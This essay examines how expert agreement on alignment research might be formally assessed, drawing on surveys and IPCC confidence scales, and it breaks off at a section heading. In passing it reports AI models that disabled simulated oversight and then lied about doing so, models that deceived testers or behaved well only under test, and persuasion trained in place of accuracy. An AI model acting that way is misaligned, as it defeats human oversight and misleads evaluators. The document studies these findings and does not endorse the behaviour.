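# Designing a formal assessment of agreement and disagreement in alignment research

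## What would a formal assessment of alignment research have to show?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that their developers or society intend. It is one part of AI safety, a term that Navaie (2026) uses in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* to cover organisational procedures and governance standards as well. The word "alignment" also has competing meanings, and Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) identify three in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*.

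Much of the argument in the field is about threat models and methods. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm. In one well-known threat model, training gives a model an aim that its developers did not intend. The model can tell a test from real use, so it behaves well in tests and acts on the aim after release. In another, the people who rate a model's answers during training cannot check every answer, so they reward the convincing ones, and the model becomes more persuasive but not more accurate. People then rely on it for work they cannot check either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that produced the middle steps of this second threat model, in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing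 correct answers.

A method is a technique for preventing or detecting such a chain. Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, might expose an aim that good behaviour conceals. Adversarial training works directly on behaviour. Developers construct inputs they expect to make the model fail, then train it to handle them. A researcher can fully accept the hidden-aim threat model and still doubt that interpretability will detect the aim in time, so nobody can answer "do alignment researchers agree?" without first specifying what they might agree about.

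### Who would use the answer

People who ask what an assessment would have to show usually have a decision to make. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, as one of four systemic risks that need assessment. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) wrote their review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, with that duty in mind. A regulator who enforces it has to decide which tests to demand and how much weight to give a pass, while a company has to decide whether its evidence justifies a release.

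Funders must choose between, say, interpretability and more realistic tests for deception. A well-described dispute may be more useful to them than a consensus, because it can show which experiment would change people's minds. Governments that negotiate with one another want common ground. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues from climate change and other cases that a shared scientific understanding is an early condition for joint action but doesn't guarantee it.

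All of them face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Officials may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for firm evidence. An assessment can show how limited the evidence is on a given point and whether more research is likely to add to it, though it cannot resolve the dilemma.

### Five ways of asking experts

No organization currently gives these readers a regular, systematic account of what alignment researchers agree on. Several procedures could contribute to such an account, and their results are easy to confuse with one another.

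| Procedure | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | Individual answers to set questions | A distribution of opinions at one date |
| Literature review | Existing studies | A summary of findings, sometimes with grades for quality |
| Delphi panel | Anonymous expert answers over several rounds, with feedback between them | Revised opinions, with reasons and remaining differences |
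| Structured expert elicitation | Experts' probabilities for precisely worded questions | A combined probability or range, reached by a stated rule |
| Assessment | A body of evidence, appointed experts and usually outside reviewers | A text on what is known, how surely, and where experts differ |

A survey collects people's opinions without requiring evidence for them, and sometimes it doesn't capture even the opinions accurately. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found that they often answered subtly different questions because each interpreted the wording differently. A literature review, by contrast, assesses evidence. When Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies, the wider field's beliefs entered only indirectly, through the choice of studies and the raters' judgement.

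Unlike either of these, a Delphi panel lets experts reconsider their answers after seeing one another's reasons. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, the organisers gave the panel numerical results and summaries of comments between rounds. Structured elicitation is narrower, since experts are asked for numbers, and the questions must be precise enough that two experts who give different numbers actually disagree.

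An assessment can use the products of all four. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, included forecasts that they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. An assessment adds a group of people who take responsibility for weighing the material and for how they word the result. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body whose scientists assess published climate research without conducting new research for the purpose.

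### Three things "agreement" can mean

One claim an assessment might examine is that AI models can strategically deceive the people who test them, that is, induce false beliefs to reach some outcome. "Agreement" on this claim could mean that the studies support the same conclusion, that experts believe the same thing, or that the members of a committee accept the same text. These three kinds of agreement do not coincide for this claim.

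The studies mostly support the view that AI models can deceive strategically. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues report, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs"; the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. In the review by Uuk and colleagues, six of the seven study ratings on strategic deception support its presence and one goes against it. That count alone would make the question seem nearly settled.

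The same review grades deception as only "weakly plausible" because of how it rated the individual studies. Three raters independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered the whole of that thing, and whether its result would carry over to real use. They settled differences by majority vote. One "insufficient" mark was enough to make a study "speculative", and mostly cautionary marks made it "weakly" plausible or implausible. Two of the six supporting studies were rated speculative and the other four weakly plausible. Most of the experiments had prompted or strongly steered the model towards deception, and studies that share a weakness provide much less evidence together than the same number with different weaknesses. The sample also favoured influential papers, and striking demonstrations attract more attention than null results.

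"Weakly plausible" is a grade for the evidence, which Uuk and colleagues carefully distinguish from a low probability. Someone could believe on theoretical grounds that deception by future systems is very likely and still accept that grade for the experiments. An assessment that gave a single rating for both would mislead its readers, whether that rating was high or low.

Experts disagree more than the direction of the studies' findings would suggest. In the *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* panel, a summary of comments on AI that pursues its own goals included both the view that deceptive capabilities are "well demonstrated" and the view that AI has no true goals and that any harm would come from human values imprinted on the model by training. People with these opposing views could have read the same papers. They disagree about whether the behaviour is evidence of the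 model's own aim or of a pattern that the experimenters drew out of it.

Wording that a group can accept may hide its members' disagreements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint text, says that evidence of control-undermining behaviour "has accumulated in controlled experiments", and that researchers' observations include "possible early warnings" of loss of control. Someone who expects deceptive AI to take power could sign that, and so could someone who thinks the models were playing a role that the prompt gave them. The wording is accurate and useful, but a signature under it shows almost nothing about which of these views the signer holds.

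Some texts are not meant to record their contributors' beliefs. Bengio and colleagues state that their report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any particular individual in the writing and advisory groups. That disclaimer is sensible for a document with more than 100 contributors, but it means that nobody can infer expert opinion from the report's sentences.

Researchers can also agree without experimental evidence. They might all expect some failure in systems that nobody has built, and a committee might still refuse to publish that expectation because its rules require published evidence.

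In climate assessment, IPCC author teams already evaluate both the evidence for a finding and the agreement on it. Under the *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2017), which came out of a meeting in July 2010, the two together determine "confidence", the panel's qualitative rating of a finding's validity. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, saw reason to survey IPCC authors on how they read these terms, a useful warning that people may not read a published definition the same way. An alignment assessment that borrowed the scheme would first have to decide which kind of agreement it was rating. It would do better to report all three: what the studies found and how good they are, how expert beliefs are spread, and who accepted the final wording.

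### What calibration means

Where experts state their beliefs as probabilities, a reader will want to know how well calibrated they are, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Suppose a researcher makes 50 predictions about next year's AI models and gives each an 80% chance. If 40 come true, the researcher is well calibrated at the 80% level. If only 30 come true, or 60%, the researcher is overconfident.

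A person can be well calibrated while knowing very little. If half of all such predictions come true, someone who answers "50%" to every one will be perfectly calibrated, but their answers will be uninformative. A useful expert also has to distinguish the events that will happen from those that will not.

A short record is also weak evidence of how well calibrated a forecaster is. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent predictions at 80% will still get six or fewer right about 12% of the time. With 100 such predictions, the chance of getting 60 or fewer right is less than one in 100,000. But predictions about AI are seldom independent. If progress speeds up unexpectedly, many of them fail together, so fifty answers may carry no more information than a handful.

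"Calibrated language", unlike calibration, is a fixed vocabulary for degrees of certainty, with a published definition for each term. In the climate panel's vocabulary, "likely" means a probability of 66 to 100%. Authors could follow this definition exactly and still be badly calibrated if the events they called likely happened only half the time.

### Why this field is hard to assess

Most scientific assessments begin with journal articles, but a good deal of the evidence in alignment is in preprints, company reports and forum posts. Pouget and colleagues point out that researchers on advanced AI often publish outside peer review because the field moves so fast. Uuk and colleagues gave up on a systematic keyword search because no stable index covers the sources they needed, and instead chose studies by influence, relevance, quality and coverage. McLean resorted to interviews partly because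 many ideas existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI laboratories.

An assessment limited to journal articles would miss much of the subject. If it admitted everything, it would have to do the checking that referees normally do, which few others seem to be doing. Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. This was a pilot with a single coder, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks runs up to about 28%. Even so, the result would be unlikely if independent checking were routine in the field.

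Evidence also goes out of date within months. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An IPCC cycle takes five to seven years, and if that trend held, task length would grow nearly 400-fold in five years. The review by Uuk and colleagues appeared in October 2026 and covers systems available up to mid-2025, which the reviewers describe as a generation behind.

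The effect on findings is clearest for situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances. Uuk and colleagues rate it "weakly implausible". Bengio and colleagues, who published eight months earlier but drew on somewhat later evidence, write that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. The two differ partly because of the dates of their evidence and partly because Uuk and colleagues wanted proof of self-knowledge rather than memory of familiar test material. Under more generous scoring, their rating shifts to "weakly plausible". The later evidence is the better guide to whether a model can recognise a test, so a policymaker who saw only the label "weakly implausible" would have been misled.

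Many of the experts work for the companies whose products are under examination, and those companies also hold much of the newest data. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk on every reference that a for-profit AI company published or that has a majority of company authors, and there are many asterisks. Their list of industry reviewers also includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Excluding people from these companies would remove a conflict of interest, but also a large share of the knowledge. Other organizations have positions too. The loss-of-control review has six authors, three of whom list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

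The deepest difficulty is that the central claims are about systems that do not yet exist. Researchers can study current models and reason forward, but they disagree about how far results carry over to much more capable systems. Safety claims add to this difficulty because, as Navaie puts it, alignment researchers must show that an unacceptable failure will not occur, and they cannot ethically test to the point of failure when the failure might be a catastrophe.

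A clean test record proves little. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the standard 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still about 3 in 10,000. As an analogy rather than a target, Navaie mentions that commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The 95% bound also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it would in real use, an assumption that does not hold under the hidden-aim threat model.

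More realistic tests would help, but Uuk and colleagues suggest that, for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to run a test realistic enough to earn a high grade. The grade could then stay low for years while the danger grew, and assessors would have to say whether the evidence was weak because researchers hadn't tested properly or because they couldn't do so safely.

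## What do existing surveys show about agreement among alignment researchers?

Surveys are the closest thing we have to a record of what alignment researchers believe. Their samples range from eight members of one team to more than 4,000 people who had published AI papers, and their questions differ too, though people often cite them as if they were all the same survey. People also quote some of the best-known results as answers to questions the surveys didn't ask. Nearly all of the surveys questioned each person only once, unlike *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which collected repeated forecasts.

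### How large the risk is

The Summit on Existential Security is an invitation-only gathering of leading figures in work on AI safety and other extreme risks. In a February 2026 survey, its organisers asked the people due to attend for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or higher.

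AI safety leaders as a group put the risk of catastrophe at 25%, but that figure hides wide disagreement. Their answers include 5%, which means odds of 19 to 1 against catastrophe, and 95%, which means 19 to 1 in favour. Some of the spread comes from the question's wording. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought that permanent disempowerment might not be bad, while another counted only futures in which human values are mostly lost. The question also doesn't mention AI, and one respondent included nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

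The organisers also asked for the year by which artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have a 50% chance of existing. They defined AGI as AI that could automate more than 90% of jobs in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033, and half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. In a sample of 59, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in 18.

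Timelines seemed to matter more when the organisers asked about resources. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), respondents gave work on takeover by misaligned AI an average of −0.14. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize or entrench power, for example in a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents who didn't favour more work on misalignment could still consider it the largest risk, because the question was about additional resources and they may think it already gets enough.

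### Whether deceptive systems can evade interpretability tools

A survey can also ask about a single step in a threat model. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, tried this in the summer of 2026. First, 14 named researchers privately rated 14 statements from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree) (CaML, *What is the alignment community thinking*). *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) then opened the second round of polls to the public on 30 July. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum cast 1,444 votes on the same statements and one more, a little under 100 per statement.

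One statement is central to the hidden-aim threat model: "Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools". Voters were asked to consider roughly the next two years. In the wider community, 84% agreed, whereas the panel averaged +0.4 with a standard deviation of 2.6, so its members were spread widely on both sides of neutral.

The numbers are too weak to show that experts have more faith in interpretability than amateurs do. The 84% counts everyone who agreed, however mildly, while +0.4 is an average, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. The panel also had only 14 people, and a 95% confidence interval for its average runs from about −1.1 to +1.9. In its summary, CaML also says that deceptive AIs "will evade" the tools, but the statement was only that they will be able to.

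The panel's comments are more informative than its average rating. One member thought that systems would evade the tools only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave a model great freedom in training its successor. Another expected a cat-and-mouse contest. Researchers can investigate which training conditions would lead to evasion, but a single agree-or-disagree scale leaves that question out.

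CaML also included the statement that most current evidence of misalignment is really models playing the role of a misaligned AI, a claim that divides readers of the deception experiments. CaML defined role-playing as behaviour cued by the setup or by a misunderstanding of the task, rather than by stable goals that persist across contexts. Unfortunately, its discussion of the results concentrates on suffering and compassion and leaves this statement out.

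### How safety researchers differ from other AI researchers

The wider field of AI is much less alarmed than the people at the Summit, though how much less depends heavily on the question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. Field then compared safety researchers with academics and industry staff on nine statements, using a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are five of them:

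| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

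The groups nearly agree that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, which is a step in many takeover threat models. They disagree about whether people could switch such a system off and whether today's methods lead to AGI. Asking only about their overall level of concern would show that the groups differ, but not which claims they disagree about.

The averages in the column for safety researchers, however, appear to come from only seven people. Ten respondents put themselves in that category, but all nine averages are exact sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, 1.29 is 9/7). Most of the safety researchers came from one Cambridge fellowship programme, which also funded the study. The 1.7-point difference on whether the risks are overstated is probably real despite these limitations, but the column can't show how much safety researchers disagree among themselves.

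Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. The causation could also run the other way, since people who aren't worried have little reason to read about alignment. Field also had each participant read one of four short articles, three of them about the dangers of advanced technology, and participants' views barely changed. This is weak evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation, since each person read only one short article.

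A much larger survey has given the public debate the figure that only 3% of AI researchers put existential risk first. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, published it in March 2026 from answers that they had collected in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 authors of AI preprints and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. (Their stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.)

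The 3% comes from an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 categories, and "existential risk" got 3.4%. But "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. Together these five cover at most 12% of answers, since an answer could go into as many as three categories. The largest single category, malicious use, got 10.6%, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some form of bad or careless use. Misuse therefore still ranks higher when related categories are combined, but it would be wrong to conclude from the 3% that hardly anyone worries about losing control of AI.

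A person's top worry also differs from their estimate of a risk. Someone can believe that AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation and still name misinformation, because it is happening now. In the fall of 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues and asked them for probabilities. According to Field, roughly 40% of them saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and impose a framing on them, and *Thousands of AI Authors* itself concedes that AI researchers may lack forecasting skill. The objection is reasonable, but an open question also has a framing, because it favours whatever comes to mind first. The two results are compatible, and anyone who quotes one as the view of AI researchers should quote the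 other too.

### Which methods deserve support

Surveys find more agreement on methods than on the size of the risk. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research from 1 to 5 on importance (whether solving the area's problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress). Of the 515 people invited, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025, each rating only the areas they knew.

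Raters agreed strongly about one area of interpretability and disagreed strongly about another. The seven or eight who rated "validating and applying interpretability methods" gave it similarly high scores. A similar number rated "feature and circuit analysis", the attempt to identify the parts of a network and trace how they work together, and their scores fell at both ends of the scale. The variance of the importance ratings was 2.95 for feature and circuit analysis and 0.55 for validation. Specialists seem to agree on the need to find out whether interpretability works but disagree on whether its core activity is worth the money. Funders could use this distinction, which would be lost in a summary that said only that experts support or doubt interpretability.

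The samples are very small, though. The top-ranked area overall got its perfect importance score from only three people. Raters who choose their own areas may also favour them, and because the scale stops at 5, high scores have little room to differ. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional, yet their advice to funders cites "strong expert consensus", which groups this small cannot show.

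Earlier work found a similar general ranking. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the views of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on the forum LessWrong. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability and least enthusiastic about theoretical work. The 17 experts McLean interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024 were most excited about interpretability, evaluations and governance research. The specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues also put evaluations near the top and the theory of machine learning at the bottom.

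The Summit attendees appear to be an exception. When asked to pick up to three sub-fields that should get significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14, well behind advocacy and policy. But the question was about neglect, and the attendees came from across the field, not only from technical research. Nobody has asked both kinds of sample the same question, so it is impossible to say whether opinion has changed.

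Berg and colleagues also asked each person for their own view and then for their guess at what the alignment community believes, a method that any formal process should copy. Respondents guessed accurately about research directions but not about timelines. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought that the community did. They also expected the community to see work on AI capabilities as incompatible with alignment, though most of them disagreed with that view.

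If researchers misjudge one another's views this badly, a few prominent people can't be relied on to describe what the field believes. However, respondents were guessing about the whole community, and Berg and colleagues checked those guesses against the answers of volunteers who completed the survey. If the volunteers were unrepresentative, some of the guesses counted as wrong may have been right.

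### Rating arguments one at a time

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) has the smallest sample of these surveys but the most useful format. In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team responded to more than 40 arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, for why AGI would probably end in ruin. For each argument, the survey shows how many people agreed or disagreed and includes their comments, without names.

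Most of the eight accepted that a misaligned superintelligence could easily take over and that training a system on a goal does not reliably give it that goal. Most rejected the claim that survival requires a "pivotal act", a single decisive step by a small group to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. They were divided on whether the world could cooperate to avoid building AGI and on whether an AI's capabilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment will.

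The team drew a list of cruxes from the disputed items, meaning questions whose answers would change people's views on the larger matter. One was whether AI systems will become useful for alignment research before or after they become capable of advanced deception. A single rating of overall pessimism would not have identified the disputed items or the cruxes.

The team also reported a flaw in its method. People often agreed with an argument as written but disagreed about how much it mattered, and many of these cases ended up as a vague "mostly agree" or "unclear". The team concluded it should have collected two scores, one for the statement and one for what the statement implies about risk. The flaw is easy to fix and affects nearly every survey here. For example, the 84% who think that deceptive AIs will be able to hide from interpretability tools might include both people who find this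 alarming and people who never relied on those tools.

Eight people from one company can't represent the field, and their answers are four years old, which is a long time in alignment research. In 2026, Rohin Shah, the same company's head of AGI safety and alignment, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, though the possibility is plausible enough to justify serious work. Wiblin introduces this as a departure from what most people in AI safety think. He may well be right, but none of the surveys described here included a question about whether people expect catastrophic misalignment by default.

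### Who gets asked

There is no register of alignment researchers, so every surveyor has had to compile a list from event guests, forum readers or people who had written certain papers. A public exchange about the Summit survey showed how much the choice of list can matter.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they held a particular cluster of views, which the critic associated with effective altruism and a few research offices. The reading list gave prominence to memos by central members of that cluster, who argued for more attention to AI-enabled human takeover. The organisers then polled the guests and reported that leaders and key thinkers agreed. The critic guessed that the cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

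In reply, the organisers' side accepted that the guests leaned towards this cluster and called that fair for an event about existential risk, but denied that the reading had much influence. The organisers had highlighted some memos at the start but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and memos on the risks of aligned AI did very well. Many guests had probably answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, although the organisers' side did not have full data on this.

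The reply on the reading list is plausible, and someone could test it by comparing early answers with late ones. The reply is weaker on the invitations, because the guests' votes can't show that the guest list was balanced when the selection of those guests is in dispute. Another participant named five other groups that care about existential risk, including academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. An attendee judged that about half of the five were decently represented.

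If the critic is right that the guests' cluster makes up 30% of the field, and the guests represent that cluster accurately, then 73% of the cluster, or about 22% of the field, wants more work on AI-enabled human takeover. Support across the whole field could then be anywhere from 22% to 92%, depending on what everyone else thinks.

Self-selection into the field also biases these surveys. People who expect AGI in a hundred years have little reason to become leaders in AI safety, so a sample of such leaders will almost inevitably report short timelines and high risk. McLean notes that all 17 interviewees at least partly accepted that AI poses an existential risk. Seven broadly accepted the story of takeover by misaligned AI and two explicitly rejected it, but the rest may not have discussed it. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, but none of the MIRI staff whom McLean approached was available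 to answer.

The CaML panel shows how the selection of respondents affects survey results. On average, the panel agreed (+1.2) that, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) matters more than work on existential risks, while the wider community disagreed (−1.2). A reader counted about half of the panel's members as working mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, far above their share of alignment research. CaML accepted the point and added a note to its report.

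The reader could make that correction only because CaML had published the panel's names. But naming people can make them less candid. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a participant in a 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers recalled feeling uneasy about giving genuine probabilities, for fear of making the community look weird, even though the survey was probably anonymous. A process can get most of the benefits of both naming and anonymity if it publishes who took part but not who said what.

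### What recurs, what flips and what nobody asked

Few findings hold across samples with different biases, and those few deserve the most weight. The gaps in the last rows of this table would be easy to fill, because doing so requires better questions more than larger samples.

| | Point | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recurs | Researchers should take catastrophic risk seriously | All three groups in Field's survey agree on average, including industry staff |
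| Recurs | Evaluations and some interpretability work are worth supporting | McLean's interviews; Berg and colleagues; O'Brien and colleagues |
| Recurs | People who work on AI risk disagree widely about its main features | Summit estimates from 5% to 95%; DeepMind's split ratings; McLean's interviews |
| Flips with the sample | Whether catastrophic risks are overstated | Field: 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.57 in industry |
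| Flips with the sample | Whether s-risk work matters more at the margin | CaML: panel +1.2, community −1.2 |
| Flips with the question | How much AI researchers worry about extinction | 3.4% name it as their top worry; roughly 40% gave catastrophe more than a 10% chance |
| Never asked | Whether catastrophic misalignment is the default outcome | People assert a majority view without a survey behind it |
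| Never asked | How good the evidence for a claim is, apart from whether one believes it | The surveys recorded belief alone |
| Never asked | How probable each step of a threat model is, given the steps before it | DeepMind's team rated arguments but gave no probabilities |
| Never asked | Which experimental result would change the respondent's mind | DeepMind's team inferred cruxes from its disagreements afterwards |

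## How does the climate panel express certainty, and would its scales fit alignment?

The IPCC's 195 member governments decide what a report will cover and negotiate the wording of its summary. The scientists who write the report judge what the evidence shows and how certain it is, and since 2010 they have had one set of scales for doing so. Those scales suit claims about AI systems that researchers can already observe. They are much less useful for forecasts about future systems, which alignment researchers argue about most.

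### How the panel produces a report

An IPCC report takes three to four years. According to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which the panel's chair and colleagues prepared for a workshop on assessment methods, scientists first draft a chapter outline at a scoping meeting. Governments then amend and agree on the outline. For the current cycle, the panel's seventh, 240 people attended the scoping meeting.

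Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors, usually five or six for every place. The panel has three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. The elected scientists who lead each group choose from the nominees. They picked 664 authors and review editors for the seventh cycle. A chapter typically has 10 to 20 authors.

The authors write four drafts, with a week-long meeting before each. They circulate the first only internally. Outside experts comment on the second, and anyone can volunteer as a reviewer, subject to screening. Experts and governments both comment on the third, which comes with a first version of the Summary for Policymakers. In the previous cycle, the working group on emissions received about 32,000 comments from this combined review. Authors must accept each comment or give a reason for refusing it. Each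 chapter has two or three review editors, who advise on contentious points and check that the authors have considered the comments.

Governments receive the fourth draft. They accept or reject the long report as a whole but approve the summary line by line, so they can bargain over its wording. Authors may then adjust the chapters slightly to match the summary. Once governments have accepted the report, the panel publishes all the outside comments with the authors' answers.

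An alignment assessment could publish review comments and replies almost exactly as the climate panel does. If a reviewer objected that the deception experiments only showed models playing a role, and the authors disagreed, readers could see both the objection and the reason for rejecting it. The panel's timetable would be much harder to copy, since evidence about AI goes out of date within months. It also depends on governments that may not cooperate. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes how, in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time to agree when the seventh cycle's main reports should appear, although the authors were well into drafting them. The chair suspended the meeting with the budget for the rest of the cycle also undecided.

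### Evidence, agreement and confidence

Before 2010 the working groups expressed certainty in different ways. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* to the guidance note, in the fourth assessment the group on emissions described the evidence in words, the group on physical science mostly gave probabilities, and the group on impacts used a mixture. The confidence scale also had numbers, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the panel's procedures in 2010, advised against using this scale to put subjective probabilities on ill-defined outcomes.

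The new guidance stopped defining confidence with numbers. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask authors to start every key finding with two judgements. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence includes theory and an understanding of mechanisms, as well as data and models. They also rate agreement as low, medium or high. In the panel's practice, this means agreement in the literature, so the rating reflects what the studies support and gives little information about what experts privately believe.

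The two ratings form a grid of nine cells. The guidance on what authors should do next covers six of them:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or a probability if possible | Confidence or a probability if possible | Confidence or a probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or a probability if possible |
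| **Low agreement** | Ratings of evidence and agreement only | No specific rule | Confidence or a probability if possible |

When authors can't give a confidence level or a probability, they report the evidence and agreement ratings instead, for example "limited evidence, high agreement". Much alignment research would probably fall in the three cells without a specific rule, where the studies are few or flawed and only partly agree. An alignment assessment would need to set rules for those cells before its authors started rating.

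Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". It rises with evidence and agreement, but no formula sets the level, and two teams may assign different confidence to findings with the same levels of evidence and agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to present findings of "low" or "very low" confidence only on matters of major concern, and to explain why they included them. They also warn readers not to treat confidence as a probability.

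For each key finding, authors must write a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that explains how they got from the evidence to the rating. It may set out the standards of evidence they applied, how they reconciled different lines of evidence, and which assumptions the finding depends on. A reader who disagrees can then look for the step they dispute. The note also suggests that team members write down their own views before discussing them, because groups tend to converge.

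### Likelihood, and how precise a finding may be

Likelihood is the panel's vocabulary for probabilities. Authors can derive one from statistics, from models or from a formal elicitation of expert views.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
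| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap by design. An event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", so "likely" doesn't rule out near-certainty. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean they have no idea. When authors have enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they give the actual range, such as 90–95%, or the full distribution. They particularly encourage information about the tails (the improbable extremes).

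Six criteria, labelled A to F, then determine how precise a statement may be. The questions in the last column are AI examples, and each would qualify only if the evidence proved good enough.

| | What authors know | What they may state | A question about AI that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, its causes are poorly understood, or nobody can measure it | Evidence and agreement only, with no confidence level | Will much more capable systems want to stay switched on? |
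| B | Its direction but not its size | Confidence if possible | Does a training method make deception more or less common? |
| C | Its order of magnitude | Confidence if possible | Does it take hours or months to break a model's safeguards? |
| D | A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence | How long a task will the best AI agent complete next year? |
| E | The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood, if confidence is high or very high | Will a given model fail a given test? |
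| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, if confidence is high or very high | How does one model's failure rate vary across a large random sample of tasks? |

The panel seems to be using these rules unchanged in its seventh cycle. Material from the February 2026 workshop still cites the 2010 note as the guidance behind confidence statements. The panel also kept the note for its sixth cycle, and Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, attributes this to a wish for consistency between reports. The panel could still revise the rules, since the workshop's organisers wanted recommendations on how systematic reviews could strengthen its treatment of uncertainty.

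### Rating a finding about present models

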